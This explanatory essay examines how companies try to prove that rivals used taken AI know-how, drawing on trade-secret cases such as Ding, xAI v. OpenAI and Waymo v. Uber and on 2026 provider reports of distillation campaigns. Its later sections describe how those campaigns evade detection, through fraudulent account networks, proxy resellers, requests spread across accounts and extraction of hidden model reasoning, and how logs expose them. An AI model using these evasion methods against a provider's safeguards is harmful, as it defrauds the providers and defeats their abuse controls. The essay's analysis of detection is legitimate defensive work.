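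Meta's hiring of OpenAI researchers does not show that Meta changed how it trains models because of what the recruits told it. Companies tend to announce the people they hire but rarely the methods those people bring. A later improvement in Meta's models would not settle the matter, because a company that hires expensive researchers usually also buys chips and data, which could explain the improvement. Singh and Agrawal faced the same selection problem, but they could count citations of a recruit's patents. OpenAI's unpublished methods leave outsiders no public record to count.

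Lawsuits sometimes produce more evidence, because a judge can order a company to hand over internal documents. Examples involving employees who changed companies include xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of taking secrets through the staff it hired, and OpenAI's dispute with Apple over a former employee. But companies sue over the departures they find most suspicious, so lawsuits are a poor guide to how much know-how an ordinary hire brings.

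An investigator with access to Birch's internal records could apply the same tests as the economists. Dated experiment logs would show whether Birch was already trying settings like Alder's before the engineer arrived, much as Singh and Agrawal looked for a rise in citations before each move. Birch's code history would show whether only the engineer used those settings or her colleagues adopted them too.

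## What have courts required as proof that a rival used taken know-how?

American courts treat an employee's theft and the new employer's responsibility for it as separate matters. Logs of copied files can be enough to convict the employee, but not to hold the new employer liable. For that, the accuser has to connect the company itself to the secret by showing what its staff asked for, knew or did. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, and xAI's suit against OpenAI illustrate these two standards, but neither case has produced a finding that a rival trained a model with the material in question.

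### The elements of a claim

A company that believes a rival has its know-how usually sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law. It must first show that the know-how was a trade secret, including that it was valuable because competitors did not know it. A training method described in a published paper does not qualify, however the rival obtained it.

The company must then show misappropriation. Judge Rita Lin listed its three forms in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), her tentative ruling on xAI's suit:

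- Acquisition means obtaining the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody got it by improper means such as theft.
- Disclosure means revealing it without the owner's consent.
- Use means using it without the owner's consent.

The owner does not have to prove that the rival gained from the know-how. A developer that trains a model with a stolen recipe has used the recipe even if the model turns out worse. The owner can claim damages for both its own losses and the rival's enrichment. Independent discovery is a complete defence. The Act also permits reverse engineering, so it is uncertain whether distilling a rival's model through a paid service could violate it.

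Direct proof of use includes finding the taken file in the rival's code, or an email in which an engineer pastes from it. Without such evidence, courts can infer use if the rival had access to the secret and its product has a similar feature that is hard to explain otherwise. Beck Reed Riden, a Boston trade secrets law firm, has collected examples. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, Autodesk alleged that a competitor's program had the same odd behaviour and bugs as its own. Shared bugs, like Muon's three coefficients, are unlikely to arise twice independently. In another case, a company with no experience in an industry allegedly obtained a rival's secrets and then suddenly released a competing product.

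WeRide, a self-driving car company, pointed to a rival's fast progress as evidence that it had used WeRide's source code. WeRide's former chief executive and former head of hardware had allegedly copied the code and started the rival, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities that, WeRide's expert testified, nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar on the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it on the bumper or the mirror. The expert said WeRide's code would only be useful with the radar there. The court granted a preliminary injunction, which restrains the defendant until trial.

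These rulings came early in each case, and none of them settled whether the defendant had used the secret. At a civil trial, the accuser must show that its claim is more likely true than not. Before that, it usually has to survive a motion to dismiss, in which the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether one could plausibly infer misappropriation from them. Discovery, when each side has to hand over internal documents and answer questions under oath, normally comes afterwards, so a developer like Alder has to build a plausible case before it can obtain evidence from Birch through discovery.

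### What file logs proved against Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. They first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

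The files covered Google's specialised AI chips, a custom networking component, the software that lets chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. This is know-how about running very large training jobs rather than a recipe for a particular model.

Logs like these can establish which files an account copied, when, and where they went, but they are less informative about people. Prosecutors said that Ding pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In such a case, an examiner has to compare the contents, because the file names will not match. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes another allegation, that an intern scanned Ding's Google badge while Ding was in China so that he would seem to be at the office. A badge record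 shows where the badge was and a download log shows what an account did, but neither shows whether anybody read or understood the files.

On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used the secrets, transferred them or tried to sell them, but the charges did not depend on whether he had. Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier rejected Ding's argument that economic espionage requires actual disclosure, Courthouse News Service reported. Prosecutors needed to prove what Ding took and what he intended.

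The evidence of intent on the theft counts was strong. Ding had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that proposed to build systems for training large models. One of its documents mentioned Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In June, Chhabria refused Ding an acquittal or a new trial, writing that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

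The espionage counts also required proof that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Chhabria held that the charge depended on Ding's state of mind while he was uploading. Ding had applied to a government-backed talent programme in China, but only late in 2023, after the uploads had ended. In August Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

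Ding's seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts his fine at $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. The judge thought the standard sentencing range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". Federal guidelines generally set higher ranges for thefts that cause larger losses, so the low range suggests that the calculation included little or no loss.

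Prosecutors did not have to show that Zhisuan trained a model with Google's methods, let alone that the methods made the model better. The case is therefore good evidence that Ding took the files, but it provides almost no evidence of their value to a competitor.

### xAI's first attempt to reach OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had hired away its staff in order to get its secrets, and it pointed to eight former employees. The central one was Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for xAI's Grok 4 model. xAI had also sued Li himself, and the court in that case had issued a temporary restraining order against him. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* explains that the court had found xAI likely to succeed on its claim against Li.

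OpenAI was the only defendant in the new suit, so xAI needed more than a theft by Li. It could allege that OpenAI itself acquired, disclosed or used the secrets, or that OpenAI encouraged the employees to take them. Alternatively, it could rely on vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, even if it forbade them to. This would apply only if the employees used the secrets after they joined OpenAI.

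Lin's tentative ruling of 30 January 2026 went through the employees one by one:

| Former xAI employee | What xAI alleged | Why it did not reach OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Downloaded source code while OpenAI was recruiting him, and revealed secrets in an interview presentation | He never worked at OpenAI, and no alleged facts showed that OpenAI encouraged the download or knew it was hearing secrets |
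| An employee who moved to a similar role | Copied source code to a personal device the day after accepting OpenAI's offer, and took a video of Musk discussing company matters | Nothing indicated that he used either one at OpenAI |
| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked for a certification on departure | People may be hostile to a former employer for many reasons |
| Two employees | Shared information with an unnamed third party | The information may not have been a trade secret, and sharing it may not have been part of their jobs |
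| One employee | Tried to get into xAI's information | The attempt failed |
| Two employees | No specific actions | There was nothing to assess |

The closest thing to evidence about OpenAI's own conduct was a set of messages between Li and an OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The recruiter replied "nw!" (no worries) to something Li wrote around the time of one of his downloads. xAI did not know what Li had written, so the reply was as consistent with an innocent exchange, such as rescheduling a call, as with theft.

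The strongest case in the table is the employee who copied source code the day after accepting OpenAI's offer, much like the engineer who took Alder's files to Birch. Records showed the file, date and device, and the timing was suspicious. Lin reasoned that if this were enough, a company would face liability whenever it hired somebody who had secretly taken files on the way out, even if nobody ever used them. She wrote that this would be "a hair's breadth away" from punishing mere possession.

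The judge dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI on 24 February. According to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, she wrote that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but that allegations about OpenAI's own conduct were "notably absent". Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* quotes one of the firm's partners as saying that xAI had to show OpenAI "actually received and used" the secrets. The statute requires less, since improper acquisition alone is enough, but xAI had not plausibly alleged acquisition either.

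Lin gave xAI three weeks to try again, but xAI asked to pause the case for six months so that it could use evidence from its other litigation. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), Lin refused because xAI should have investigated the facts before it sued. This rule protects companies from suits that amount to a search for evidence, but it also makes it harder for an accuser when the rival holds the evidence, as Birch does.

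### The recruiting presentation

xAI's next complaint relied mainly on one event, the presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was considering him. By xAI's account, OpenAI targeted Li because it was behind in his specialities. He described his work to OpenAI's head of research and met leaders of its post-training and reinforcement learning teams. xAI also alleged that OpenAI usually asked candidates to present a past project, and that it knew or should have known that Li's presentation would cover xAI's training techniques.

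Li's slides allegedly contained know-how that rivals would want, including xAI's training recipes, which methods had worked best, and the problems it had found in training its models. The first page was marked "confidential material". An xAI engineer confirmed that the slides contained several trade secrets.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, issued on 15 June 2026, Lin rejected xAI's main argument that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets by asking him to present his work. Lin held that asking candidates about past work is a routine part of hiring, and that a candidate can discuss a subject such as reinforcement learning without revealing secrets. If the question alone were enough, every employer that asked it could face a lawsuit. xAI had alleged that OpenAI asked about "technical aspects" of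 a project, but it alleged no facts suggesting that OpenAI asked for xAI's proprietary methods.

xAI also argued that OpenAI should have stopped considering Li once it heard what he was revealing, and that its continued interest encouraged him. This would work only if the interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. xAI offered the confidentiality label as evidence, but to get from the label to OpenAI's knowledge a court would have to infer that:

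1. Li showed the first page or read the label aloud, although he may have used the slides only as notes.
2. The interviewers took "confidential" to refer to xAI's information, although Li had also promised OpenAI to keep the recruitment itself confidential.
3. They realised that the information was valuable enough to be a trade secret, and was not merely sensitive.

Each inference had an obvious innocent alternative, and xAI alleged no facts that ruled out any of these alternatives. The court did not assign probabilities to the three inferences, but an investigator who thought each one 70% likely would put the chance that all three were true at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

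Lin compared the facts with an earlier case in which a company allegedly received a technical report from the biotechnology company Genentech. The report's cover bore Genentech's name and the words "Internal Only", and whoever supplied it told the recipient not to show it to others. xAI had not filed Li's slides with its complaint, so Lin could not tell how detailed they were. xAI also did not allege that the label named xAI.

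In the separate case, Li had refused to say whether he gave xAI's secrets to OpenAI, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. A civil court may sometimes draw an adverse inference from such a refusal. Lin noted that this inference could at most suggest that Li disclosed secrets, not that OpenAI recognised them.

Even if OpenAI had known, xAI's claim over Li's alleged disclosure of the secrets would still have failed, because by xAI's own account OpenAI only listened. Lin read "acquisition" in the Act as requiring active conduct, so passively receiving a secret does not count, and xAI had not alleged facts in this complaint showing that OpenAI went on to use or reveal anything. Under this reading, know-how can pass to a rival without the rival breaking the Act. Courts also don't test the facts on a motion to dismiss, so the dismissal doesn't show whether OpenAI's engineers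 learned anything from Li.

Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the claim again. Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal. On the same day, OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, arguing that xAI had "sued OpenAI first and looked for evidence later". xAI replied that it had evidence of former employees taking confidential information. Lin refused OpenAI's request on 30 September. Konnath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* that she ruled the allegations had fallen short but were not "objectively specious".

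Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI makes similar accusations, but it concerns components and drawings for devices, not the training of models.

### What discovery added in Waymo v. Uber

The dispute between the self-driving car developers Waymo and Uber shows what an accuser can learn once it gains access to the other company's internal information. Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that one of Waymo's engineers, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files shortly before he left to start a company, which Uber then bought. Waymo also had evidence that Uber's technology was similar to its own. A supplier had accidentally copied Waymo on an email showing an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's design. The board was for lidar, a laser sensor that maps a car's surroundings.

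The court ordered early discovery, and the most important document was a forensic report that bore on what Uber knew. Lawyers for the two companies had commissioned it before the purchase, and it covered the devices of Levandowski and some of his colleagues. Uber fought to keep the report private, but an appeals court ordered its release in September 2017. It showed that Levandowski had kept confidential Google material. Judge William Alsup had already concluded that Uber knew, or should have known, that he had taken files. xAI had no comparable evidence about OpenAI, and lack of knowledge defeated its claims about Li's presentation.

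Discovery still did not settle whether Uber had used Waymo's know-how. Uber maintained that the 14,000 files had never reached its systems. In November 2017, shortly before the trial was due to start, the judge learned of a letter written for a former Uber security employee, which alleged that Uber staff had used self-deleting messages. He postponed the trial so that Waymo could investigate. The companies settled in February 2018, five days into the trial and before the jury reached a verdict. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information.

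The strongest evidence of use came after the settlement. In November 2019, more than a year and a half after a trial that had not resolved whether Uber used the know-how, Uber told investors that an independent software expert had made adverse findings about certain functions in its self-driving software, and that it might have to redesign them or pay for a licence. Reaching those findings took a specialist with access to Uber's code. The disclosure did not include how much the functions had improved the cars' driving.

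### Can anyone trace a secret into a trained model?

Sarah Tishler, a partner at Beck Reed Riden, argues that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that an AI developer used taken know-how. She notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that they do not fully understand how their own models work. If the builders cannot say how particular inputs produced particular abilities, she argues, an outsider could hardly show that a stolen file did. She adds that courts increasingly require an accuser to describe its secret precisely, which is difficult if its own staff cannot explain what the system does.

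The argument is right about outsiders, but the builders' ignorance is a weak reason for it. Builders do not understand how a model's weights produce its answers, but they can know exactly which code, data and settings went into the training run, because their systems record them. If Alder's unusual settings are in the code that trained Birch's model, Birch has used them, whether or not anyone can explain their effect on the weights. Paired training runs, with and without the settings, would measure the gain without requiring any understanding of the model's inner workings, though they may take a great deal of computing power.

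The larger obstacle is that Birch holds the code and the logs. Tishler accepts that any proof of use will be found in discovery. Until then, she recommends looking for the outward signs that worked in earlier cases, including implausibly fast development and patents filed soon after the alleged theft. These signs are harder to interpret in AI.

WeRide's argument from speed depended on a ten-week gap that its expert thought impossibly short. Birch's better model came nine months after the hire, which at the rate of progress RAND cites is long enough for ordinary research to more than halve the computing needed for the same performance. An expert would struggle to testify that Birch could not have improved without Alder's files. The inference that Birch used taken know-how would be stronger if it had never worked on the problem before and had matched a rival's unpublished method within weeks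 of the hire.

The argument from shared quirks, as in *Autodesk*, works better against developers that publish their weights or methods. Anyone can inspect the design of Moonshot's K2, for example, because its weights are public. An accuser has nothing comparable to examine when a company publishes neither.

xAI's suit never tested Tishler's argument. Lin dismissed it because xAI could not show what OpenAI's recruiters had requested or what its interviewers had understood. Emails, interview notes and testimony could answer those questions without anybody opening a model, but xAI had no right to them until its complaint survived.

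Such records are also easy to delete, so Tishler advises accusers to demand their preservation at the start. In the WeRide case, the court ruled against AllRide in 2020 because AllRide had destroyed emails and other records. There was no trial on whether its cars had been running WeRide's code.

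## What do a provider's usage logs show about a rival copying its model?

A developer that suspects distillation starts with better evidence than xAI had, because the rival usually obtains the model's outputs by sending a great many requests to the developer's own servers. The provider, meaning the company that sells access to the model, can log each request and its answer. These logs can show that answers reached a rival, but they seldom show that the rival trained on them, because training takes place on the rival's computers.

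During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three American security agencies reported campaigns to copy AI models, and every developer they named was Chinese. They published counts and conclusions but not the logs, so outsiders have to rely on their summaries.

### Spotting a campaign

A provider sees a customer's sign-up details and payment method. For each request, it also sees the network address, the time, the metadata attached by the customer's software, and the text of the request and answer. A single request rarely reveals copying. In an example from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a prompt asking for expert data analysis looks like ordinary work but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models,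 CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs, including round-the-clock use with no idle periods and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once.

The number of requests per account is a poor guide to copying, because operators can spread requests across many accounts. In a September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic said that traffic from Alibaba had peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds day and night. Anthropic attributed another 400,000 requests over 20 days to the electronics company Xiaomi, through more than 1,500 accounts. Those accounts averaged about 13 requests a day each, which one programmer could easily send.

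Distillers are rare among a provider's customers, so even an accurate test will flag many innocent accounts. Suppose 24,000 of 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and a test catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 21,600 distiller accounts and 9,976 others, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts are innocent. Looking at groups of accounts reduces this error, because hundreds of accounts rarely share payment methods and daily patterns of use by chance.

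Resellers make it harder to group accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so customers there often buy it through proxy services known as "transfer stations". A reseller pools requests from thousands of customers, so its accounts, like a distiller's, run all night and pay in the same way. These signs therefore distinguish a proxy from an ordinary customer better than they distinguish a distiller from a reseller's other clients. One proxy network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

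### Naming the company

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. It claimed high confidence, citing network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same operators on their platforms.

| Company | Exchanges | Stated basis for naming it |
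|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Metadata led to specific researchers at the company |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic did not say what the metadata contained. It might, for example, include a username that a researcher also uses on a public code-sharing site. That match would link the researcher to some of the accounts, but the provider would still have to link the researcher to the employer and those accounts to the rest of the group.

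The copying is easier to link to the employer here than in xAI's case, because hundreds of coordinated accounts making millions of exchanges would be an expensive private project for an employee. xAI could not show that OpenAI itself had done anything with what Li took.

Tying a whole group of accounts to a rival is harder than tying a few, and the reported volume of copying depends on it. Suppose a provider, Alder, finds 600 accounts that share payment cards and have made 5 million exchanges. Metadata ties 20 of them to researchers at a rival, Birch. If Birch controls all 600, it received 5 million answers. If a reseller runs them and Birch is one of its clients, Alder has to examine the requests to estimate Birch's share. If 40% of the requests follow the same templates as those from the 20 known accounts, the estimate falls to 2 million. Alder would be right to name Birch in either case,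 but a figure of 5 million could be 2.5 times too high.

Anthropic reported in September that some accounts carrying Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different companies often use the same proxy networks. It still gave a single total for each company, with no margin of error.

OpenAI made a narrower accusation eleven days before Anthropic's February post. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI told American lawmakers it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees using disguised methods to access its models. Just Security says the lawmakers were the House Select Committee on China, and that OpenAI also claimed DeepSeek staff had written code for this purpose. These claims are evidence that DeepSeek staff accessed OpenAI's models and probably that know-how passed to DeepSeek. They also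 give Anthropic's account of DeepSeek some independent support, since OpenAI relied on its own records.

Google reported at about the same time that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google said companies and researchers were seeking a competitive edge. The requests are evidence that someone collected Gemini's answers, but without a named recipient they don't help explain any particular rival's progress.

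### Seven companies and 190 million exchanges

In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of the largest distillation campaign it knew of, in a letter seen by Reuters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the letter. Anthropic's September report gave figures for that campaign and four others, and described the conduct of two more companies without figures.

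| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the company did | Furthest stage claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Collected Claude's reasoning for training | Use, in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Answered its own customers with Claude and kept some of the exchanges | Use, in unnamed models |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Answered some of its customers with Claude and collected its reasoning | Transfer, for the purpose of training |
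| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Had Claude clean up collected reasoning and grade answers | Probable use |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Put its own users' sessions through Claude to make training data | Transfer, for the purpose of training |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought other people's exchanges with Claude | Use |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a reselling service through a shell company | Transfer, by inference |

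The exchanges total about 190 million, but they are not all the same kind of evidence. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as those of their own models. A company might do this only to give its customers better answers. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges, so Moonshot could have kept at most 23 million from this traffic.

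Zhipu's total number of exchanges overstates how much new material it received. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of the exchanges counted in one ten-day period to tidy up reasoning it had already collected.

In SenseTime's case the logs have the opposite weakness, because they may contain no request from the company. Users had reached Claude through intermediaries that recorded their conversations and sold them. Anthropic's logs would show those answers going to the intermediaries' users. A provider that counted only a rival's own accounts would miss these sales.

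### Evidence that the rival trained with the answers

Some requests reveal what the sender plans to do with the response. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide, a way to produce the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Such requests are good evidence that somebody meant to train a model, but they do not identify the model or show that the training went ahead.

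Anthropic states without qualification that the material Alibaba collected helped train three versions of Qwen, but does not explain how it knows which versions. Alibaba's requests might have identified the models, because Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its internal systems for building them. If so, Anthropic could show an auditor the relevant log entries.

The claim about SenseTime comes closest to direct evidence of use. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and then to launch and monitor training runs. A model that monitors a run has to read the run's output, so Anthropic's logs should contain part of SenseTime's training record. Usually only the receiving company holds such a record, as Birch does in the invented case. Anthropic's account is only a few sentences long and does not name the model that SenseTime trained.

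In February, Anthropic described a campaign by MiniMax and said it had detected the traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic said this gave it "unprecedented visibility" from data generation through to launch. The order matters because answers collected after a model's release could not have helped to train it. The traffic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks with software tools, and its timing fitted MiniMax's product plans.

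Anthropic saw the requests and the later public launch, but not the training in between. MiniMax could have used some of the answers to compare its model with Claude, or saved them for a later model. American agencies have since said that MiniMax also used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software work, which may have helped it but is not distillation.

Anthropic also reported that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer collecting the best available training data would be expected to do this, but so would a reseller's customers. In its September report, Anthropic alleged that MiniMax ran a reselling service that offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, and inferred that the service's purpose was to collect exchanges. If part of February's 13 million exchanges passed through that service, the customers may have chosen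 the new model themselves. The campaign is strong evidence that MiniMax obtained Claude's outputs and fair circumstantial evidence that it trained on them, but Anthropic did not observe the training.

Stronger evidence that developers used a rival's outputs has come from the people who did the training. *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, government documents and company materials. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used two OpenAI models to produce training material in several languages.

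These papers show that researchers used the provider's model in the experiments they describe, but not that Alibaba trained its commercial models the same way. Researchers who publish such work presumably see no reason to hide it.

American developers have also trained on competitors' outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's account that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. An admission in court by the head of the company that used the outputs is better evidence of that use than any provider's log.

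### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American agency that protects civilian networks, issued a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed the campaigns.

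The White House had made a similar accusation in an April memo about "tens of thousands of proxy accounts," quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The September advisory was far more specific, listing the American models each company had drawn on and in some cases the model the company had trained. It claims that Moonshot used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.

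These are claims of use, but the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without the records that connect them. According to the agencies, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026. That volume is at least plausible, since Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges with Z.ai, which would total 3.4 billion tokens if each contained 1,000.

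The dates in the DeepSeek entry are harder to accept. According to the entry, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 early in 2025, but the twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may explain some of the list, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the stated period ended. The agencies may have merged evidence from several campaigns. Whatever the reason, the list cannot show what went into the original V3 and R1.

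It is also slightly odd that the Moonshot entry includes gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI published its weights for anyone to download. A developer can generate answers from the model on its own computers, without an account or any record in OpenAI's logs.

The advisory may not be independent of the companies' disclosures either. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same logs. They may also have their own intelligence, which they would be unlikely to publish. Treating the advisory and Anthropic's reports as separate confirmations could therefore mean counting some of the evidence twice.

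The agencies add that distillation gave these companies much shorter development times and lower costs. Usage logs cannot establish these gains. Measuring how much distillation improves a student model requires experiments.

### OpenAI's later disclosures

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, gives a more cautious account. OpenAI noticed the first activity in early July. The campaign sought the model's protected reasoning, the intermediate working that OpenAI hides from users, and OpenAI judged it "consistent with adversarial distillation", meaning unauthorised distillation. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern, or about four each. That volume would not have singled them out, so OpenAI must have relied on what the requests contained.

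By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, it had linked about 15,000 users to the activity. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was related. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to add any, "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful" and did not give a success rate or the number of users it linked to Moonshot. The disclosure therefore establishes that transfer was attempted, but not how much Moonshot received.

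IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes a later report by The Information, a technology news site, that both companies had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train newer models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Information cited people with direct knowledge, whose testimony would be strong evidence of use if they worked at DeepSeek or Moonshot, but much weaker if they worked at OpenAI, where they could have seen only the requests. Nobody has published records that would settle whether the companies trained on those outputs.

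The same article reports Anthropic's estimate that its new safeguards had reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. The estimate covers only the harvesting that Anthropic can detect, so if distillers had learned to hide better, the reduction would look larger than it was.

OpenAI returned to the subject on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. OpenAI attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, according to the Spanish outlet OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The weekly figures measure enforcement, so they would rise if OpenAI searched harder, even if the number of distillers stayed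 the same.

### What the accused reply, and what the accusers want

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. The ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, so the dispute is over who sent the requests and whether they had permission. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials offered to act in cases of proven theft, Mediafax reports. Proof would have to come largely from logs that the American companies hold.

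None of the six companies replied to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Moonshot had denied in July that it created Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought at the time that it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI, Tom's Hardware reports. In the Global Times article, Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, called Anthropic's charges an attempt to hold back China's technology. Less than three months later, Anthropic included SenseTime among the companies it accused of distillation.

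The accusers also have their own interests. Moonshot and the others compete with Anthropic and OpenAI by giving models away or selling them cheaply. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls on chips. In its February post, it argued that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls fail, when much of that progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* notes that the post coincided with a debate over chip exports.

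Anthropic's interest in export controls doesn't make its counts false, and the company had some reason to keep quiet, since it was admitting that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its safeguards. That interest matters most for the claim with the least evidence, that distillation explains a large part of Chinese progress. The argument for export controls depends on this claim, but Anthropic's logs record only requests and answers, so they can't show how much distillation contributed.

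### What an outside auditor would need to see

An auditor could check a claim of transfer without reading every exchange. For MiniMax, the auditor might draw 300 of the 13 million exchanges at random and look for ordinary customers' requests. Finding none would give 95% confidence that such requests made up less than about 1% of the total. This works for a campaign of any size, provided that the auditor draws the sample rather than the provider.

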